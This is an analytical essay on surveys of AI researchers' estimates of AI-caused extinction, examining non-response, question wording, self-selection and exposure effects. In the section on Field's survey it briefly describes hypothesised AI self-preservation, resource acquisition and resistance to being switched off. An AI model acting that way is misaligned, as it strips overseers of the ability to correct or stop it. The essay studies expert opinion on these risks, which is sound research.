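Most of the researchers who gave 25% or more are probably not safety researchers. AI Impacts estimated, as a rough upper limit, that 10.3% of respondents in 2023 were. If that share was the same in 2024, and every one of those safety researchers gave 25% or more, they would still make up only about 40% of the high-estimate minority. The other 60% would have given answers typical of a risk specialist without working in the field. Being worried is therefore not enough to make most researchers change careers. If self-selection explains the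 gap, it must involve only a small part of the worried population, perhaps those who were also drawn to the work or knew people doing it.

### Optimists who still give extinction a chance

Many of the people who gave catastrophe a substantial probability also expected AI to do more good than harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts noted in its summary that confident optimists and confident pessimists were both rare.

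These answers are consistent because the HLMI question lets people spread their probability over five outcomes. A respondent might give 30% to extremely good, 30% to good on balance, 20% to neutral, 10% to bad on balance and 10% to extremely bad. They would think a good result three times as likely as a bad one, and still give extreme disaster the same 10% that the median author gave it on the general question in 2024.

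The medians from the first edition show a similar mixture. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports them as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, in order from extremely good to extremely bad. The two good outcomes add up to 45% and the two bad ones to 15%. All five add up to only 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Means would also have added up to 100%, but the medians for different outcomes can come from different people, so the five medians together might not match the answers of anyone who took the survey.

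Respondents who gave catastrophe a high probability did not necessarily want AI development slowed sharply. The 2024 organisers asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower pace, and 29% chose the current pace. Only 9% chose "much slower". Even if all of that 9% had given catastrophe a probability of at least 25%, about two thirds of the people with estimates that high must have chosen a different answer. Far more respondents, 72%, wanted more AI safety research.

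## How wording and non-response move the numbers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its December 2024 survey didn't reply. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results have non-response bias. This bias can create a false gap between the estimates of risk specialists and those of their wider field, or make a real gap look smaller. The choice of whom to invite, the wording of the question and the format of the answers can have the same effects.

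### How far the missing answers could move the result

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who stayed silent. Portfolio's figures give a response rate *r* of 10.3%, and a share *s* of 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. If all the non-respondents would have given less than 10%, the share among everyone invited would be

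r × s = 0.103 × 0.51 ≈ 5%.

If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be

r × s + (1 − r) = 0.053 + 0.897 ≈ 95%.

The replies alone therefore can't establish whether concern is rare or almost universal in the field, though either extreme would require a very odd pattern of replies. For the true share to be 5%, every invitee with an estimate of at least 10% must have replied, but only about one in 19 of the others.

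A more realistic assumption is that people with high estimates were somewhat more or less likely to reply than everyone else. If they were *k* times as likely to reply, the odds that an invitee has a high estimate are the odds for a respondent divided by *k*.

| How invitees who would give at least 10% behaved | Their share of all invitees |
|---|---|
| All of them replied | 5% |
| They were three times as likely to reply as others | 26% |
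| They were twice as likely | 34% |
| They were equally likely | 51% |
| They were half as likely | 68% |
| Every non-respondent was one of them | 95% |

Even with a threefold difference, a quarter of the field would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. This fits a comment in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 edition, that the survey's 15% response rate didn't undermine its main conclusions very seriously.

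Critics usually suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. If they are right, the field's true median is below 10%, and the gap between the field and the specialists is larger than it looks. The gap would disappear only if at least half of all invitees had estimates of 25% or more, the median at the 2026 summit. Since only 26% of respondents gave an estimate that high, people with such estimates would have to be about a third as likely to reply as everyone else, and there is no sign that they are.

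### Evidence about who answered

Katja Grace describes several checks in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, mostly on the 2023 survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders, hoping to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If many people had objected to the extinction questions, more of them should have quit at that point.

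According to Grace, only around 15% of people who see any of the survey's questions leave without answering. They can view three pages before the survey requires an answer, and only the third mentions extinction. If 2024 followed the same pattern and everyone who left would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% among all who opened the survey would be about 43% instead of 51%.

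A much larger number probably never opened it, and could have guessed the subject only from the organisers' names or from earlier editions. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no affiliation or logo and others with various ones, including MIRI's. All the logos she tried drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. This is weak evidence, because she was trying to get more replies and changed other things at the same time, but a strong effect from the logos would probably have shown up.

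The most informative check is the 2023 median for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of alarm about it, so activists probably didn't produce the 5%. The check is weaker evidence on whether equally uninterested people who ignored the email would have given the same answer.

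Response rates also varied between groups, but the known differences are small and don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the field's estimates.

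In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined, and only twelve did. Two mentioned consequences they wanted to avoid, such as encouraging campaigns to slow AI down or drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks it possible but unlikely that something like 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and says that even then the effect on the results would be small. If that 10% would all have given low answers and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving a probability of at least 10% would fall from 51% to 46%.

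Grace is right that a five-point change is small, but it would be enough to move the finely balanced 2024 median below 10%. Grace calculates that the 2023 median, by contrast, would have stayed at 5% even if the least worried 5% of people had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question. Non-response could therefore undermine the claim that half the field gives at least 10%, but it is hard to explain away the large minority who do.

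Grace also cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that about 10% was normal for lists of more than 20,000 people. The AI Impacts response rates are ordinary for a survey of this size, but the sample could still be biased. As a better test of bias, she suggests offering some invitees much more than $50. If the people who reply only for the larger sum give the same answers as the rest, non-response is probably not biasing the results much.

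### The dispute over the questions

Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer the survey email. She suspected that those who respond are more junior or keen to be heard.

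Dietterich clearly left the sample because of his views, but his objection about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. The question on the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence assumes that such machines will exist, while the general extinction question refers only to "future AI advances". Both had a median of 5% in 2023, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the result. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Two people who both say 10% may be imagining quite different events, so their matching numbers are little evidence of whether they agree on the danger.

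Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think and that she has written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the *FAQ* she adds that such surveys are easy to fund, which leaves little reason to please any one donor, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The organisers' interests may still have influenced which questions they asked, but they published the exact wording, so critics can judge the questions directly.

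### Who was never invited

The bounds of 5% and 95% apply only to people on the invitation list. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented on that list, which even a full response wouldn't correct, and inviting more of them could raise the average. Mitchell noted that the conferences devoted to AI ethics were left out. Researchers who publish there may well be more concerned with present harms than with extinction, so inviting them could lower the average.

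The choice of machine learning conferences seems to matter less. AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023 and got similar answers on extinction. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used a much weaker sampling frame for the interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff that it released in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were over-represented.

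### One probability or one main worry

The University College London survey that asked researchers for their main worry sampled from a broader group than AI Impacts did. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) drew 99,516 names at random from people who had written AI preprints, including researchers in companies, and analysed 4,260 responses. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, about five months before the AI Impacts survey, so AI progress between the two can't explain much of the difference.

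O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. The 15% that AI Impacts reports for its 2023 survey counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. Both O'Donovan's team and AI Impacts accept that people who choose to answer may not be typical.

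The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote a response. Researchers sorted the responses by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per response. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, the largest category, and 8.8% for misinformation.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the researchers divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although loss of control and disempowerment are central to AI Impacts' questions. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, since some answers may have had more than one of these labels. That is still a small minority, and combining the various kinds of misuse in the same way gives nearly 25%.

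This result differs from the AI Impacts result mostly because the question asked researchers for one main worry, which measures priorities rather than probabilities. Even among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that naming a danger makes it seem more important. A respondent who had never considered extinction may produce a number only because the survey asked for one. An open question avoids this problem. Their objection that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views is weaker, since the AI Impacts survey asked for probabilities and received widely varying answers.

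The choice of question also affects how large the gap between specialists and other researchers looks. Asked the open question, most risk specialists would presumably name existential risk, or something close to it, as their main worry, since they chose to work on it. The two groups would then differ by far more than the factor of 2.5 between their median probabilities. They seem to disagree more about what deserves attention than about how likely catastrophe is.

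### When a catastrophe can be a financial loss

A broad definition of catastrophe can make a group look much more worried about extinction than it is. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their estimates. Assuming no further safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities.

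That is higher than the mean of 18.3% that machine learning authors gave for extinction or disempowerment with no time limit. But an outcome counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times the study's death threshold.

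Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could push individual risks above or below 10%. The 24 estimates can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

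News reports tend to blur these distinctions. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* placed the panel's answers beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. The article explained the definition but reduced the separate estimates for 24 risks to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. If a specialist answered Hinton's question and a broad sample answered the Delphi one, equal percentages would hide a very large difference in how dangerous they thought AI was.

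A figure reported as the probability of an event may actually be a forecast of what other experts will say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of their fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect some colleagues to call it rapid. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and later corrected it.

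### Percentages and one-in-X answers

Wording can shift AI researchers' forecasts of dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in 2023 their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more than 69 years earlier than their date for full automation. Wording affected their answers about extinction less. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents that year, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This 13-point difference is still larger than the likely effect of people refusing on principle to respond.

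Karger and colleagues found the largest effect in a 2023 experiment on answer format, which Grace discusses in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. When they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X", the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the ordinary format. A shift of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. On the log-odds scale, it is roughly twelve times the distance between the summit attendees and the machine learning authors.

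One interpretation is that people who write 5% often mean "very unlikely" and would choose a far smaller number if the form made it easy. Grace doubts this, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also finds it hard to believe that the many people who answer 10% or 50% mean something tiny. As far as she knows, nobody has reproduced the effect, and she adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower numbers than other researchers.

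These are good reasons to think that rounding isn't the cause, but they are less persuasive against the possibility that many people have no settled probability and make one up from cues in the question. A percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 100, and an example about lightning suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands. Because Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the format together, we can't tell from their result which mattered more, or which set of answers was closer to what people believed.

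A change of format would alter the ratio between specialists' odds and the wider field's only if it shifted one group's odds by a larger factor than the other's. People who have rehearsed an estimate for years may be harder to sway with an example about lightning, but this is a guess. Testing it would require randomly assigning people within each group to one of the two formats.

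## How self-selection alone could produce the gap

Self-selection produces a gap between risk specialists and their wider field whenever researchers disagree about a risk and the more worried ones are more likely to choose to work on it.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 give catastrophe a probability of 1%, 400 give 10% and 200 give 40%. Their average is 12.4%. Now suppose 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 10% of the third go into risk work. Those 44 people have an average of 22.8%. The average among the people who stay falls only to 11.9%, so the departures would barely change the result of a survey of the field.

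### The formula for a threshold

The size of the effect has an exact formula if the log-odds in a field follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and only people above some threshold enter risk work:

selected mean = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

Here μ is the field's mean log-odds, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much researchers disagree. The standardised threshold, *a*, is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(a) is the share of the field below the threshold, so 1 − Φ(a) is the share above it.

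If everyone in the field agreed, σ would be zero and selection would have no effect. If the threshold is at the field's mean, *a* is 0, φ(a) is 0.40 and half the field lies above the threshold, so the entrants' mean is 0.80 standard deviations above the field's. If the threshold is one standard deviation higher, 16% of the field qualifies, and the entrants' mean is 1.53 standard deviations above the field's.

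The formula gives the same result whether everyone above the threshold enters or only one in a hundred does, as long as the entrants are typical of the people above it. This matters for AI because most of the machine learning authors with high estimates have stayed in their field.

### What the December 2024 answers predict

Suppose risk specialists came only from the more worried half of the machine learning authors in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey. The middle person in that half is at the 75th percentile of the whole field, so the specialists' median would be about 25%. The median at the 2026 summit was also 25%.

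The specialists' mean can be bounded too. The field's mean of 18.3% is the average of the means of its two halves, so those two means must add up to 36.6%. On the percentiles Hanania gives, a quarter of the field is between 0% and 1% and another quarter is between 1% and 10%, so the lower half's mean is between 0.5% and 5.5%. The upper half's mean must then be between 31% and 36%, a range that includes the summit mean of 34%.

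To apply the formula, we need a value for σ. The log-odds of the authors' answers aren't normally distributed (the 25th percentile is 2.40 below the median and the 75th is only 1.10 above it), but only the upper half matters for a threshold at the median. In a normal distribution, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so σ is 1.10/0.674, or 1.63. The entrants' mean log-odds would be −2.20 + 1.63 × 0.80 = −0.90, which is a probability of 29%.

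If the threshold is raised so that only the most worried 16% of authors could enter, the same calculation gives 57%, and for the most worried 2% it gives 84%. Risk specialists are few compared with machine learning researchers, but their answers are far lower than those of the field's most worried few per cent. So if self-selection explains the gap, belief must have a fairly weak influence on who enters.

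### A change of mind with the same median

An exposure effect could move the median by the same amount. If the people who enter risk work were a random sample of the machine learning authors, and studying the subject tripled the odds they each gave to catastrophe, someone who had given 10% would now give 25%. The table compares this with selection from the upper half. The quartiles and tripled mean marked "about" depend on the fitted curve.

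| | Lowest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, December 2024 | near 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 18.3% |
| Only the upper half enters | 10% | about 16% | 25% | about 42% | 31–36% |
| Everyone's odds triple | near 0% | 3% | 25% | 50% | about 30% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 5% | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34% |

The two models differ most in the lower tail. If everyone's odds had tripled, about 15 of the 59 summit attendees should have answered 3% or less, but none did. Selection from the upper half fits the lower quartile much better, but it rules out answers below 10%, and the lowest at the summit was 5%. Its upper quartile looks too low, but it could be 50%, because the published figures don't show how the authors' highest answers were distributed.

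The better match isn't good evidence for self-selection, because the only reason to put the threshold at the field's median is that it gives the right answer. An exposure effect can match the summit just as well if its size varies between people. Someone who says 1% because they have never considered the question probably has more to learn than someone who says 10%. If studying the question multiplied the odds by 16 for people at 1% and by 3 for people at 10% and 25%, and left everyone in the same order, the three quartiles would become 14%, 25% and 50%, as at the summit. Exposure may also have raised some people's estimates before the organisers chose whom to invite and left out those with low estimates. The attendees also didn't all come from machine learning, so the authors' answers may be the wrong starting point for both models.

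More detailed data wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose log-odds in a field are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that, instead of jumping at a threshold, the chance of entering rises in proportion to e^(bx), where *x* is a person's log-odds and *b* measures how strongly belief affects entry. The entrants' log-odds are then also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of μ + bσ². A random group of researchers who had all multiplied their odds by the same number would give the same distribution of answers.

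For a median of 10% and the fitted σ of 1.63, a *b* of 0.41 moves the median to 25%. At that *b*, a researcher whose odds of catastrophe are three times a colleague's is only about 1.6 times as likely to enter the field. A later survey couldn't distinguish this mild selection from a tripling of specialists' odds after they entered, even if all of them answered, because both would produce the same answers at every percentile. Telling them apart requires knowing what the specialists thought before they entered.

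### Joining, leaving and being chosen

The Harvard audience described earlier gives some evidence of selection at entry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant correlation between how much people had previously heard about the arguments and their initial estimates. If hearing the arguments had made this audience worried, those who had heard more should have arrived with higher estimates. But newcomers have little reason to attend such a talk unless they are already alarmed, while people who know the arguments might come out of professional interest. Comparing people within the audience could therefore hide an exposure effect in the wider population.

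If specialists who become less worried are more likely to leave the field, studying the risk can appear to raise people's estimates even when it doesn't. Suppose 100 specialists all start with an estimate of 20%, and after five years of study 50 have moved down to 10% and 50 have moved up to 30%. Their average is still 20%. If 40 of those who moved down then find other work, the average among the remaining 60 is 26.7%, and five out of six of them will truthfully report that studying the subject made them more worried. The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers could have missed people who left, because it asked how views had changed since entering the field but drew most of its invitees from organisations where they still worked.

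At AI companies, the people who leave may instead be the worried ones. Jacob Coxon, whose estimate was high, resigned from Anthropic. But staff don't leave because of their estimates alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high, SMARTmania reports, yet he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A company could therefore keep many of its most worried employees if they think they are useful there.

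Employers, funders and event organisers select people too. An organisation founded to reduce a risk has reason to prefer applicants who believe the risk is real, and doubters may find it harder to get grants. MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than other respondents in the 2021 survey, which could reflect whom MIRI hired, who applied, or what people came to believe there.

One critic of the 2026 summit described a process in which organisers invite people partly for their views, ask them to read memos by central figures, poll them, and report the result as what leaders in the field think. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with related views, but replied that many attendees had already considered the questions and had probably answered them before reading the memos. This reply addresses the memos' influence but not the choice of guests.

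### When the arguments are selected

Even someone with no initial opinion can end up with a biased estimate if people have searched harder for arguments on one side. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made this point about AI in a 2023 essay. He wrote that a small and intelligent community had spent much time producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against.

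Suppose there are 20 good arguments for danger and 20 against, and each should raise or lower a reader's odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1.2. Someone who knew all 40 would end up with the odds they started with. But if researchers have found 15 of the arguments for danger and only 5 of those against, a reader who weighs these 20 fairly but treats them as the whole case will end up with odds about six times too high (1.2¹⁰).

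Sceptics' career choices can produce this imbalance. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters argued that someone whose first reaction is that the risk is below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident. If pressed, these sceptics would probably give weak reasons, and the specialists would have good replies. After years of work, the sceptics might have a much stronger case. Sempere adds that newcomers' objections tend to differ, so specialists can answer each newcomer separately without anyone weighing all the objections together.

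Sempere compared this with Christian apologetics, the organised defence of Christian belief, whose full-time practitioners far outnumber its full-time opponents. He also noted that defenders of evolution had prepared replies to creationists, and they were right. Specialists who outnumber their critics can therefore be correct, but their success in debates with newcomers is only weak evidence that they are. Sempere used the point to argue against estimates of 70% or 80%, and still put the chance of doom at around 10%.

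This kind of selection makes the distinction between self-selection and exposure less useful. The reader in the example changed their mind by studying, so a before-and-after survey would record an exposure effect. But the size of that effect would depend partly on who had chosen to make a career of producing arguments.

### Optimists in the wider field

Selection probably lowers the broad sample's estimates too, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to build it. If the two selection effects were equally strong in log-odds, the median before anyone chose a career would have been about 16%, which is halfway between 10% and 25% on that scale. Half of the gap would then be due to machine learning authors being less worried than usual.

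Most of the available evidence on optimism in AI is about predicted dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared published predictions of human-level AI and found that researchers working on artificial general intelligence expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and that people outside AI expected it later still. AI Impacts suggested that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. The samples were small, with 13 predictions since 2000 from general-intelligence researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a similar warning about expert surveys but credits AI Impacts for it, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

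How soon people expect AI is also separate from how well they expect it to go. People who expect it soon may build it if they welcome it or become risk specialists if they fear it. Someone who thinks it is a century away has less reason to do either. Selection for short timelines could therefore raise both groups' estimates relative to the public's, while selection for hope or fear pushes the two groups apart.

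AI Impacts accepted that general-intelligence researchers might have given different dates because they knew something others didn't. It also argued that selection bias was probably no larger than the gap between the groups, because it saw few reasons to expect other effects in the opposite direction. But the bias could be larger than the gap if studying a subject moves people the opposite way, as may have happened in the philosophy of religion.

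### Philosophers of religion

Bourget and Chalmers (2014) surveyed professional philosophers about 30 central philosophical questions, including whether God exists. *A Consensus for Theism?* (2015) reports that about 70% of philosophers were atheists and 19% were theists. Among philosophers of religion, about 72% accepted or leaned towards theism. The odds of being a theist were therefore about eleven times as high for these specialists as for philosophers overall. The odds of giving catastrophe a probability of at least 25% were only about three times as high for summit attendees as for machine learning authors.

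Philosophers have offered much the same explanations for this gap as people have for the one in AI. Either specialists know the arguments for God's existence better and those arguments are good, or believers are more likely to take up the subject. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012) describes a debate among philosophers about whether the specialists' majority should make dissenting colleagues less confident and whether outsiders should defer to it. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias could explain the majority.

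Others defended the specialists by criticising the wider profession. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if there are relevant experts on God, they are philosophers of religion, and that continuing selection has shaped the views of philosophers in general. The point about selection also applies to machine learning researchers.

The timing of beliefs helps to separate the explanations. If philosophers of religion mostly believed in God before they took up the subject, its arguments can't be what first convinced them. *A Consensus for Theism?* reports that a study of the question supported selection. A critic of the discipline went further, concluding from the figures that it loses some of the believers who enter it. If so, selection accounts for more than the whole gap. Suppose 80% of philosophers of religion were theists when they entered and 72% are now. Selection would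 have raised the share by 61 points, from 19% to 80%, and studying the subject would have lowered it by 8, leaving a gap of 53 points.

Early beliefs can also have a lasting influence on how specialists judge arguments. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked academic philosophers of religion how factors such as upbringing and education had influenced their work. Philosophers call these influences irrelevant because they can produce a belief whether or not it is true. De Cruz concluded that such factors definitely influence philosophers of religion and, more tentatively, that this should worry us.

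The parallel with AI is weakest on where people's initial beliefs come from. Many people grow up with a belief about God and meet the philosophical arguments much later, but few grow up with an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A book may have raised a future safety researcher's estimate from 2% to 20% and led them to change careers. A survey on their first day at work would record only the 20%, so the increase would look like self-selection even though it came from studying the arguments.

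## Whether studying the arguments changes estimates

People who know the arguments for AI risk well tend to be slightly more worried than people who don't, and some newcomers become more worried when they first hear them. Neither finding shows that studying the subject explains why risk specialists give higher probabilities than their wider field. People who are already worried may read more about the subject, and the participants in the two studies that recorded a change in probabilities were members of the public, not machine learning researchers. When an experimenter randomly assigned AI researchers to short readings about the danger, their views hardly changed.

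### How closely knowledge and worry are linked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

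Field asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, but the detailed results contradict this.) The alignment problem was better known, though 33% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

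Respondents also rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers tended to cluster into two views. People with the "controllable tool" view thought future AI would have no goals of its own, that humans could always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

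Field concluded that experts fall into two camps, but the correlations would look much the same if people were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents also held parts of both views. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

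People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated with thinking the risks overstated at only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

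Other evidence also suggests a weak link. In interviews with machine learning researchers in 2022, those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. If thinking about it greatly raised people's estimates, theirs should have been lower, although a modest difference might not show up in the median.

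### Why worried people might know more

People who have studied the arguments can be more worried than those who haven't, even if studying changes nobody's mind. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers are worried about AI before they read anything about the risk. Half of them then read about it, as do a tenth of the 800 unworried researchers, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 180 readers, 100 are worried (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-readers (12%). A survey would find a strong link between reading and worry.

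Recruitment may explain much of Field's correlation. All the averages reported for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Those seven gave an average of 1.6 out of 5 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the other respondents averaged about 3.3. If the seven also scored about two points higher on a five-point scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence, these differences would produce a correlation of roughly −0.16, about 70% of the one Field found, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else. Studying the subject may have made the seven worried, or they may have sought the fellowship because they already were.

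Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of familiarity with an argument. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI. Someone who considered the arguments, found them weak and stopped reading might never learn the vocabulary, and would then count as uninformed.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it, which could be true of some researchers. Crude self-ratings tend to weaken correlations, so the real link between knowledge and worry may be stronger than −0.23. But even a stronger link wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. To find out, researchers have to question the same people before and after they meet the arguments.

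### Changes straight after exposure

The public event at Harvard in March 2026 comes closest to a test of people's probabilities before and after hearing the arguments. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had gathered counter-arguments beforehand and then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes. One counter-argument was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

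About 180 people chose to attend the evening event. Of the 129 who answered the survey beforehand, 89 answered again afterwards. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 29 of the 89 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

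Because people answered in bands, the mean is the better guide. It rose by 0.26 in log-odds, a large effect for about an hour of studying the arguments and almost a third of the gap between the 2024 mean for machine learning authors and the mean at the 2026 summit. Missing answers probably don't explain the increase, since the 40 people who gave no second answer would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points to cancel it.

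In the table, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
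| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People with more previous exposure had not arrived with higher estimates. This is evidence against explaining the pattern as newcomers learning something the others already knew, although, as explained earlier, self-selection in the audience could hide an effect of previous study. By the end of the evening, people with less previous exposure tended to give higher probabilities than people with more. Perhaps a talk raises estimates only temporarily, or perhaps further study brings them back down. The second explanation would fit the experts' small decrease, though that came from only two people.

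The event had no comparison group, and people answered the second survey just after listening to a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure, although the poll was anonymous. Nobody surveyed the audience later, so it is unknown how long the change lasted.

Shorter arguments had less effect in an informal exercise with about 570 members of the American public, who were not AI researchers and had not sought out a talk on the subject. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, including the claim that humans will build highly capable systems that pursue goals incompatible with human welfare. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and immediately estimated the chance again.

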